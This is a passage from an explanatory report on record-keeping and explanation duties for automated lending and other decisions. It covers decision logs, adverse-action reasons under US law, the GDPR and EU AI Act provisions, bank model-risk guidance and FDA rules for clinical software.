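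Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, and the amount grows with the number of steps in the calculation. This is manageable for a scorecard with a dozen weights but a serious obstacle for a language model with billions. Most lenders would find it much simpler to show the model to a supervisor in confidence. The proof also wouldn't reveal errors in the input data, such as one of the missed payments belonging to someone else.

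Another option is a processor with a protected area that signs a statement of which program it ran, though anyone checking that statement has to trust the chip's manufacturer. In a test that Solozobov cites, logging a computer's activity in such an area slowed heavy workloads by 2 to 7 percent, but the test didn't involve running AI models. That processor had 128 megabytes of protected memory, which is enough for a scorecard but far too small for a large language model.

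### When a decision can't be replayed

Kroll's argument that engineers can make any system's past outputs reproducible applies best to firms that control the whole system. Alnasir writes that a rerun may depend on more than the model's weights, including how software prepares the inputs, the random seeds and the hardware. Hardware matters because computers round numbers, so two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such a small difference rarely matters for a credit score unless the score is almost exactly at the threshold. In a language model, it can change one word, and the text after that word may then differ too.

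Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so a new run with the same prompt may produce different text. The lender must therefore store the summary the officer read. Generating the summary 50 more times would show how often the missed payments tend to appear, but not whether they appeared in the officer's copy.

A replay also requires the old model, but suppliers withdraw models and may change them without notice. *Silent Updates*, an investigation cited in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, looked at nine model developers and seven hosting companies. It found that none published information that would let an outsider verify that the model being served was the one in the documentation. A lender that rents a model can record the version name it requested, but it can't take a fingerprint of the model file because it never receives the file. It could run the same test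 cases every week and log the answers, which might at least reveal a sudden change.

### Intact records that are false or incomplete

The applicant's record could pass every check described so far and still wrongly list two missed payments. Solozobov notes that a decision record is faithful to the data the system received, which may differ from the data it should have received. The lender's log is therefore good evidence of which figure the lender used, but only the bureau or the applicant can show that the figure was wrong.

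People can also enter false information from the start. In one of Brandes's invented records, three annotators had split two to one over how to label an item. Brandes rewrote the record to make the vote unanimous, and the false version passed all four automatic checks. Someone could detect the lie only by comparing the record with one that the decider hadn't written, such as the voting software's log.

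People do adjust or falsify records in practice, although it isn't clear how often. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which some respondents described coworkers doing so. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. A hash chain with an outside copy would have exposed those changes, but it can't detect an entry that was false when first written.

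A chain also can't show that an entry was never made. Brandes relies on work by Zhao and colleagues, who showed that a log written only by the audited firm can't prove that nothing is missing. An outside count can help. If a printing company posted 10,000 refusal letters for the lender and the log contains 9,940 refusals, the auditor knows to look for the missing 60.

### Personal data in the log

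A log that nobody can alter is hard to reconcile with a person's right to have their data deleted. Solozobov recommends storing a hash of personal data instead of the data itself, but a hash gives little protection to values that are easy to guess. Someone who wants to know an applicant's income can hash every whole number of euros up to 200,000 and look for a match. At the speed Nakrani measured for complete log entries, this takes less than five seconds.

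The lender should therefore add a long random number to each value before hashing it, and store the value and the random number outside the chain. If it deletes both, the hash left in the chain reveals practically nothing, and the chain still passes its checks. But nobody can then reconstruct the refusal, so the lender has to decide in advance how long it may need the data.

The log also contains data about staff. The record above shows that officer 117 accepted a refusal within about a minute, which is useful to an investigator but could be used to rank employees by speed. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs shouldn't become a pretext for surveilling workers, and recommend restricting access to them and logging who reads them.

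### Records that link events without justifying them

Even accurate, complete records may fail to justify a decision. *From Traceability to Justifiability* describes a software team whose release system approved a new version based on test results. The field that should have identified the tested version was blank in all fourteen test records, so nothing showed that the tests had been run on the version being released.

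The paper calls a release justifiable if its records meet four conditions:

- The software that the team tested is the software it released.
- The model version, instructions, tools and settings are also the same, apart from declared differences between the test and live environments.
- The evidence comes from testing that combination, not an earlier one.
- Someone entitled to approve it did so, for this use and after seeing the evidence.

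Suppose the lender tests its language model with prompt version 6 and the head of credit risk approves the results. An employee then puts version 7 into use. No one has tested the prompt the model now uses to summarise applicants' files, even though the log correctly records every event, with times and names, and an investigator can follow all the links. Software that compares the fingerprints of the tested and live prompts could block the change before it affected an applicant. The approver would still have to judge whether the tests of version 6 were adequate, because comparing fingerprints can't show that.

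Few existing tools make this check easy. The paper's August 2026 survey covered the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 for building and releasing software and 27 for running models or agents.

| Recorded by default | Software release (20) | Models and agents (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the software or model file | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Where the software, model or agent came from | 0 | 11 |
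| Fingerprint of model version, instructions, tools and settings together | 0 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms give each combination a version number by default. A version number is less reliable than a fingerprint because it can stay the same when the combination changes. On Vercel, for example, a team can change which model answers requests without creating a new deployment. Language models helped grade the platforms, and a platform may not behave as documented, but each grade is based on named pages that anyone can check.

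The paper also examined 30 public software projects, 15 of which had adopted tools for signed release records. Five of the 15 had complete, verifiable links between the released files and the records. Two did not, and the other eight couldn't be checked on the site where they published their releases.

The new formats for AI decisions have even less of a track record. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) applied the decision format to agent software from several vendors, but used worked examples rather than decisions from a working business. Until platforms record the whole combination, a lender can fingerprint its own prompts, tools and settings, and have its release software reject any untested combination.

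## What reasons must be given to the person affected?

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons, which must describe factors it actually used. In the European Union, someone who receives a fully automated decision can ask how the system used their data to reach it, and the firm can't refuse to answer just by citing trade secrecy. Neither law requires the firm to show the person that the decision was right. A lender that stores the drivers of every refusal can meet both duties fairly easily, but often another firm holds those records.

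### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, also requires lenders to explain refusals. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide for lenders, quotes the rule that citing internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough. An American lender therefore couldn't have explained a refusal to OQ just by citing her score of 85.96.

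The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation of it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must name every factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

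The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess that the period was too short, but they probably couldn't guess how "type of occupation", which appears in a sample letter in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, counted against them.

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can send the reasons with the decision, or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them and then provide them within 30 days of her request.

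When a model and a loan officer both take part in a lending decision, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the model's score led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors in the model. If the applicant passed the model and the officer turned her down after reading her file, the reasons must be things the officer reviewed. If her score fell in a grey band and the officer then refused her, the reasons must come from both stages. The lender therefore needs to record which stage produced the refusal as well as what the model calculated.

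### From lost points to reason codes

Lenders usually express these reasons as *reason codes*, which are short standard statements of the factors that counted against an applicant. A scorecard produces them by simple subtraction. Suppose an invented scorecard has a pass mark of 200 and an applicant scores 170. The lender compares her points on each factor with the average points of other applicants:

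| Factor | Her points | Average just above pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 15 | 75 | 35 |
| Use of credit limit | 30 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 30 | 20 | 32 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 42 | −3 | 40 | −5 |
| Recent credit applications | 45 | 35 | −10 | 38 | −7 |
| Total | 170 | 202 | 32 | 240 | 70 |

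The CFPB's interpretation accepts either comparison. A lender that gives two reasons would cite length of residence and payment history if it compared the applicant with those who barely passed, or payment history and use of the credit limit if it compared the applicant with all applicants. Either letter would be lawful and accurate about the same 170 points.

The interpretation also permits other methods that produce substantially similar results. A lender might instead measure how far she fell below the maximum for each factor. If the card awards up to 80 points for length of credit history, she is 35 points short, and the lender could cite that factor even though she did better on it than the average applicant, a result that would be hard to defend as substantially similar.

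On a scorecard, each shortfall equals the factor's Shapley value against the same comparison group, with the sign reversed. SHAP extends this subtraction to models that don't assign separate points to each factor. In the invented black-box model from earlier, the effect of missed payments depends on how much of her limit the applicant uses. The model therefore has no separate score for her missed payments, so the lender has to choose a method for dividing up the total, and reasonable methods can yield different factors.

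The reasons drawn from a complex model are more reliable when the lender groups similar inputs, such as different kinds of late mortgage payment. But under Appendix C, a lender that treats bank references and other credit references as distinct factors should disclose them separately. A grouped reason may therefore be less specific than the CFPB expects.

### The circulars on complex algorithms

Two CFPB circulars address such models. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, Circular 2022-03 warned that a lender can't excuse breaking the rules by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that ticking reasons on the sample letters' checklists is enough only if those reasons are specific and were the principal reasons for the decision.

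Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) objected that the second circular called for more detail than the CFPB's own forms. The forms let a lender cite an unsatisfactory payment record, whereas the circular mentioned details as specific as a business's location.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which represents consumers' interests, counts 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day. In the Federal Register (2025), the CFPB said it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, and was cutting back enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". While it reviews the documents, it doesn't intend to prioritise action against firms that depart from them.

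The withdrawal changed the law less than it might seem. Appendix C contains much the same warning that a lender doesn't comply by ticking the closest reason on a checklist if the listed reasons aren't the factors it actually used. For example, a lender that ignores references from finance companies should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The official interpretation makes no exception for opaque models either. The CFPB is now less likely to act against a lender that sends vague letters, although NCLC advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

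The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026, but it did not change the section on notices. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) covers discriminatory effects, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists notices of refusal among the provisions that did not change.

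The amendments may still make a reason less useful to the person who receives it. Under the earlier rule, an applicant who learned that length of residence had counted against her could argue that this factor disproportionately disadvantaged people of her national origin and that the lender had no adequate business need for it. The amended regulation excludes that argument unless the lender deliberately designed or applied the factor as a proxy for national origin. A pending lawsuit seeks to overturn the change, and NCLC notes that some state laws still allow such claims, as does federal housing law for mortgages.

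### When a score is itself a decision

European law covers automated decisions in general, not only those about credit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If the article allows such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

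In *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it. The rights attached to such decisions therefore apply against SCHUFA, the credit agency that scored OQ, as well as against lenders. The ruling left open what an explanation had to contain. It also made OQ's rights depend on how heavily the lender relied on the score, which an applicant usually can't see.

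### CK and the ten-euro contract

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien and Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court considered what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused CK a contract worth ten euros a month because her credit standing was too low according to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments.

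CK asked how the company had reached its result. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an Austrian court found in a final decision that the company had not given her meaningful information about the logic, and had not adequately explained why it couldn't. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing that decision but declined because it thought the company had already disclosed enough. CK appealed, and the Vienna administrative court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" requires.

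The Court answered that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. Under both this standard and the American rule, which uses the words "actually considered or scored", a plausible account that the system didn't follow would be insufficient.

The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a description of every step in the calculation meets that standard. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let the person affected express her point of view and contest the decision. A formula CK couldn't follow would not help her do either.

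The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The black-box lender could tell its applicant how many fewer missed payments, or how much lower use of her credit limit, would have changed the decision. She would learn which of her data mattered and roughly how much, without seeing the formula.

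A short scorecard makes this duty much easier to meet. SCHUFA's table of twelve criteria is close to being both the algorithm and an understandable explanation of it, so the company doesn't need a separate explanation method that might misrepresent the algorithm. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* presents the new score as a response to concerns that the Court's rulings had intensified.

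### Who weighs a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet Austria had relied on trade secrecy, as SCHUFA had with OQ. The Court accepted that trade secrets can limit what a person receives, but a company can't decide that limit itself. It must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that deny access as a general rule when a trade secret is involved, as an Austrian provision did.

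National courts are still working out how much explanation is required. Germany's top civil court, the BGH, heard four cases on whether and how far SCHUFA must explain its scores. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* ("The principle of ineffectiveness in German SCHUFA case law", Janal, 2026) set out the background shortly before the ruling. Its title plays on the duty of national courts to make EU rights effective.

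In October 2026 the BGH rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of secrecy. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company must explain how it weighs each type of data. The judges also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. They sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, so how much detail SCHUFA must give remains unsettled.

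An Austrian ruling of March 2026 was more favourable to the industry. *CRIF verteidigt seine Auskünfte vor dem VwGH mit Baker McKenzie* (2026) reports that the country's top administrative court allowed companies to withhold partial scores or parts of a calculation if these would reveal a protected method. This is the account of CRIF, the credit agency that won the case. The case grew out of a dispute about what counts as a "copy" of someone's data. CK used a different right, so the ruling doesn't necessarily conflict with the German one. But an applicant needs partial scores to work out her own reason codes, and if courts often protect them, she will have to rely on what the agency chooses to mention.

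### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions made without real human involvement, which leaves a large gap. If a loan officer reads the file, considers the model's score and then refuses the loan, Article 15(1)(h) may not apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover such cases.

Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to anyone affected by a decision that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, which include those for credit scoring and recruitment, but the article excludes those used to run critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies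 only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so CK would still use the GDPR.

She has to ask the *deployer*, the organisation that used the system, rather than the company that built it. For a loan, this is normally the lender.

An applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 of the Act before December 2027. The 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for Annex III systems until then. Article 86 is in a different chapter, with a general start date of 2 August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rules to establish which systems are high-risk.

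### When the supplier holds the records

A lender that buys a score may know only the number and its own cut-off. It could truthfully tell an applicant that the score played a decisive role and that hers was too low, but that would tell her almost nothing. Such an explanation is expressly insufficient under American law. It is unclear from the wording of Article 86 whether it would cover "the main elements of the decision".

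The two legal systems place the duty on different parties. In the United States it falls on the lender, and the sample letters tell applicants that the credit bureau played no part in the decision and can't supply the reasons. The lender must also disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries, but it must still give its own reasons for the decision. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* notes that the 2022 circular held lenders responsible even when another company supplied the model. That circular is no longer in effect, but Regulation B still puts the duty on the lender.

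After *OQ*, a European scoring agency has to explain a decisive score itself. It has the records to do this, but it may not know the lender's cut-off or what else the lender considered, so an applicant may need to ask both firms and combine their answers. Mondaq advises firms that use SCHUFA scores to be ready to tell consumers how the scores influence the firms' decisions.

A lender can close most of this gap by contract. The contract should require the supplier to deliver, with every score, the factors that lowered it, the comparison group and the model version, and the lender should store these with the decision. If the lender asks for them only when an applicant complains, the supplier may have to run her data through a newer model, and the reasons would then explain the new score instead of the one the lender used.

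### What a lawful explanation is worth

Critics argue that firms can satisfy these laws and still tell people very little. SmarterArticles describes three works from 2026. A systematic review finds that research meant to connect the law with explanation methods mostly fails to do so. A legal scholar in Poland calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". The third work, by three researchers in Germany, shows that popular explanation methods can't tell someone whether the decision about her was wrong, which is the argument Freiesleben and colleagues make.

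The criticism is strongest when the data are correct. A refused applicant who reads "length of residence" knows what the lender used, but she has no more grounds to have the decision reversed than the SCHUFA customers who lost points for moving home. The American rule explicitly allows this. A lender must disclose a factor even when its link to repayment isn't clear, but doesn't have to defend it in the letter.

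A brief reason can still be very useful when the data are wrong. The black-box lender's applicant had two missed payments on file, one of them somebody else's. Suppose her letter gives a reason from the CFPB's sample checklist, "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". She learns nothing about the formula, but under American law she can get a free copy of her credit report if she asks within 60 days, and she can dispute a wrong entry with the bureau. Correcting the entry would bring her risk below the lender's limit. She would still have to apply again or persuade the lender to rerun the model, but without the letter she might never have looked at her file.

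This works only if the letter points to the faulty entry. If the mistake is in the fifth most important factor and the lender names only four, she has no reason to check it. A Colorado law addresses this by requiring banks, from 1 January 2027, to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan or new account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state has since adopted rules that extend its definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

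Reasons are still useful to an applicant who has the data, because few people will want to read through several hundred inputs. The applicant can check the entries behind the stated reasons first, then the rest if those are correct.

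## What must firms record and show to supervisors and professional users?

Someone refused a loan can check whether a missed payment on their record is theirs, but they cannot check whether the lender tested its model properly. Supervisors and the professionals who use the system have to do that. Most rules for these two groups cover how firms build, test and monitor a system. Few require a firm to show what drove a particular recommendation, so a black-box model can usually comply. The clearest exception is a US test for medical software, which exempts a product from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations themselves.

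### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the *provider*, which develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If a lender buys credit scores, the scoring company is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out the logging duty. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must make it possible to:

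- identify situations where the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or where someone may have substantially modified it;
- support the provider's monitoring of the system after its release;
- support the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The article specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera with a watchlist. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article has no such list for systems that score credit or assess job applications. Their providers have to decide which events serve the three purposes, and the traceability only has to be appropriate to what the system is for.

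Much of the loan refusal record described earlier, including the inputs, model version and output, would serve those purposes. But Article 12 doesn't mention the drivers of a decision or the assumptions behind it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* matches the article to common engineering tools. A log of every prediction lets a provider find the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour and detect *drift*, a change in the data or the model's performance over time. For example, a provider could use the log to see that applicants' average use of their credit limits had risen from 30 to 45 percent, but not to learn why any applicant was refused.

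*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of this kind are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about roles, delegation and oversight. In the loan refusal, for example, a log of inputs and outputs would show a 12 percent risk and a refusal, but not that the officer decided without seeing the credit bureau's file. A court might hold that the deployer can't monitor the system without that information. The Act's wording doesn't settle the question, so a lender that wants to be safe should record what its officers see.

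### What providers must tell deployers

Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover, among other things:

- the system's intended purpose;
- its accuracy, how the provider measured it, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it;
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
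- the arrangements for human oversight;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose model has no such ability has nothing to describe. The provider must still meet the general requirement that the deployer can interpret the output, though the article doesn't specify how far interpretation must go. For example, a loan officer can interpret "12 percent" to mean that about 12 in 100 similar applicants would default without knowing which factors produced the figure. The lender may need those factors when an applicant asks for an explanation under Article 86.

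Article 13 doesn't use the word "assumption", but a warning that accuracy will fall if borrowers change their habits would come close to stating one, since that is a foreseeable circumstance. Annex IV of the Act explicitly requires a system's technical documentation to give the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions. However, the provider keeps that documentation for the authorities and doesn't have to give it to the lender.

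### How long to keep the logs

Baig and Kazmi's *Article 19* explains that providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Under *Article 26*, the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change it.

Six months is a short time to keep logs on a loan that may be disputed. The data protection commissioner took about two years to reject OQ's complaint, and a firm that had deleted its logs after six months would have had none to show by then. A lender could reasonably decide to keep logs of credit decisions for at least as long as applicants can bring a claim.

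The duty to keep logs covers only those under a firm's control. If a lender rents a scoring service and the scoring company stores all the logs on its own systems, the lender may have none to keep, so the lender's contract should give it a copy.

A bank or other deployer that is subject to EU rules on the internal governance of financial institutions meets the Act's monitoring duty by following those rules. For many lenders, the Act will therefore add less to existing supervision than it appears to.

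### The delay to 2027 and 2028

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems such as those for credit scoring and recruitment, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

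Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A scoring company that releases a model in November 2027 could still sell it to new lenders in 2029 without Article 12 logs. It's less clear whether refitting the same formula to newer borrowers would count as a significant change. The exemption encourages companies to release systems early and then leave them unchanged, which is a bad incentive for models that depend on borrowers behaving as they used to. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

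The duties may also narrow for AI in many regulated products. The European Union now allows limits on specific requirements, including those on logs and instructions, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects.

### Unfinished standards

Technical standards are meant to turn Article 12's general purposes into something an engineer can build. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft logging standard from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, went out to national members for comment in May 2026. It covers how to choose and regularly reassess which events to log, how to store and protect the logs, and which events to log for each of Article 12's purposes. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, notes that the draft separates changes inside a system, for example in its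 data or performance, from changes outside it, for example in its users or environment. Under the draft, providers should also choose the events through risk management, so two scoring companies could follow the standard and still keep different logs.

The European draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which describes common logging capabilities and a shared way of organising the information. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the European standard would link this technical content to the Act and create a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities would presume a system following the standard complies with the law. Neither standard was final in early June 2026. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* then listed the international standard as under publication, a stage that takes up to seven weeks. The European standard,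 the only one of the two that can create the presumption, had further to go.

### American banks: from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

American supervisors have expected banks to document their models' assumptions since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7. This guidance followed the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks had relied on models that underestimated how much losses would occur together. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

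| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Documented well enough for an outsider to understand the key ones | Assessed and documented during validation; more of them means more risk |
| Conceptual soundness | Review of the design and the evidence for its methods and variables | Similar, but interpretability measures or benchmarking may replace a review of theory |
| Effective challenge | Critics with incentives, competence and influence | Critics with expertise, independence and standing |
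| Vendor models | Bank should obtain development evidence and plan for the vendor's withdrawal | Bank should understand and monitor the model, though it may not get code or data |
| Review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

**Assumptions.** Under SR 26-2, banks should consider risks that several models share because they rely on the same assumption. The lender in the earlier example assumed that borrowers would behave as they did in 2022–2025. If its credit score, loan prices and loss forecasts all depend on that assumption, they could all fail at once. Such overlaps are easy to find in an assumptions log, where someone can search for every model that uses entry 14.

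**Conceptual soundness.** A model is conceptually sound if its design makes sense for its purpose. This is hard to establish for a large neural network because no theory of lending predicts what its weights should be. The Federal Reserve now accepts that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than a review of the theory. A bank could apply SHAP to thousands of refusals, or train an additive model on the same records and compare the two models. The comparison would also produce the accuracy figures Rudin wants lenders to report.

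Neither method is enough by itself. The bank would still have to test SHAP's drivers on the model. Two models can also agree because they learned the same mistake, as the neural networks and logistic regression in the pneumonia study probably did with asthma.

**Outcomes.** Banks should also compare predictions with what happened. Suppose a lender accepts 2,000 borrowers, each with a predicted default risk of 5 percent. It should expect about 100 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, chance alone will rarely produce more than 120. If 140 default, the model or one of its assumptions has probably failed. This check works only for people who received a loan, because the lender never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. It could keep refusing people because of somebody else's missed payments, and its results would not show the error.

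SR 26-2 describes effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes. Besides expertise, the critic needs independence and enough standing for others to act on the criticism. Robodebt shows why, since the scheme continued for years even though officials knew it was unlawful.

Robodebt averaged people's income by dividing it by 26. That calculation would probably not count as a model under SR 26-2, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that don't rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. The exclusion spares banks from validating every spreadsheet, but a simple calculation can still do enormous harm depending on how people use it, as Robodebt's did.

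**Vendor models.** The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, yet expects the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. The bank can measure performance on its own borrowers without the vendor's help, but it depends on what the vendor will disclose about the design and development data. It now has less leverage to get this information, because it can no longer tell the vendor that its supervisor will criticise the bank for departing from the guidance.

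SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. This change in force may matter more than any change in wording. Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew several related documents on the same day, including the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models.

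In SR 26-2, *model risk* means the potential for adverse financial consequences. Wrongly refusing an applicant costs a bank very little, so even a bank that follows the guidance closely may give her case little attention. Her main protections are anti-discrimination law and the rules on reasons for refusal.

### The case for and against leaving out generative AI

SR 26-2 leaves out AI agents and generative AI, which produces text or images. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that other AI models remain covered. In the loan refusal, the credit score falls under the guidance but the language model that summarised the applicant's file does not. The bank is still supposed to use its general risk management to decide what controls the summary needs.

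There are good reasons for the exclusion. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the 2011 guidance was made for conventional statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing their careful use. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change because it leaves room for responsible innovation. The guidance also defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, and a written summary isn't a quantitative estimate. A bank can't check a summary against a later outcome, as it can check a predicted risk against actual defaults.

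The main objection in American Banker is that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Under the old guidance, each model had a named owner, an independent validator and performance limits. AI agents work in networks in which one agent's output becomes another's input, so an error can spread through a whole process with nobody clearly responsible. The article cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to use autonomous agents within two years, while 21 percent had a mature way of governing them. According to the article, examiners are likely to keep asking how banks test and monitor these systems, but banks no longer have an agreed standard for answering.

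The exclusion is also flawed because it depends on the technology rather than the task. If a bank replaces its boosted-tree credit score with a language model's risk estimate, the guidance no longer covers the score, even though the new one does the same job and is harder to inspect. The poor fit of the old methods justifies different tests for summaries and agents, but not the lack of specific guidance for a language model that produces a number, because a bank can still compare that number with actual defaults.

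The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request gathers views and creates no duties for banks.

### Canada and the securities regulators

Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has set a wider scope. Its Guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, counts AI and machine-learning methods as models and has no separate exclusion for generative AI. The language model that summarises loan files would therefore probably need an entry in a Canadian bank's records. Under the guideline, institutions should keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, and have someone other than its developers review it. They should apply stricter controls to riskier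 models, and they remain responsible for models they buy.

IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, issued a supervisory toolkit in 2026. IOSCO can't impose duties on a broker or fund manager, so the toolkit affects firms only through the national regulators that use it.

### When medical software escapes device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including many programs that recommend diagnoses or treatments. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

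1. The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. Software for patients doesn't qualify.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

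The fourth criterion gives developers a commercial reason to make their software inspectable. A developer that keeps its method hidden can still sell the product, but has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices. These may include approval before sale, and meeting them usually delays the product's release.

The FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients;
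- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and why they matter;
- in plain language, how the developer built and tested it, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- for each patient, the relevant facts and any missing or unexpected inputs.

These are recommendations, and a developer may use another approach that achieves the same end. The FDA asks for the descriptions even for complex or proprietary software. It also advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader.

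In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on medical records and the radiologist's findings. The developer discloses the program's purpose, users and outputs. The program is still a device because doctors can't tell which information it considers, whether the training and test data were independent and representative, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

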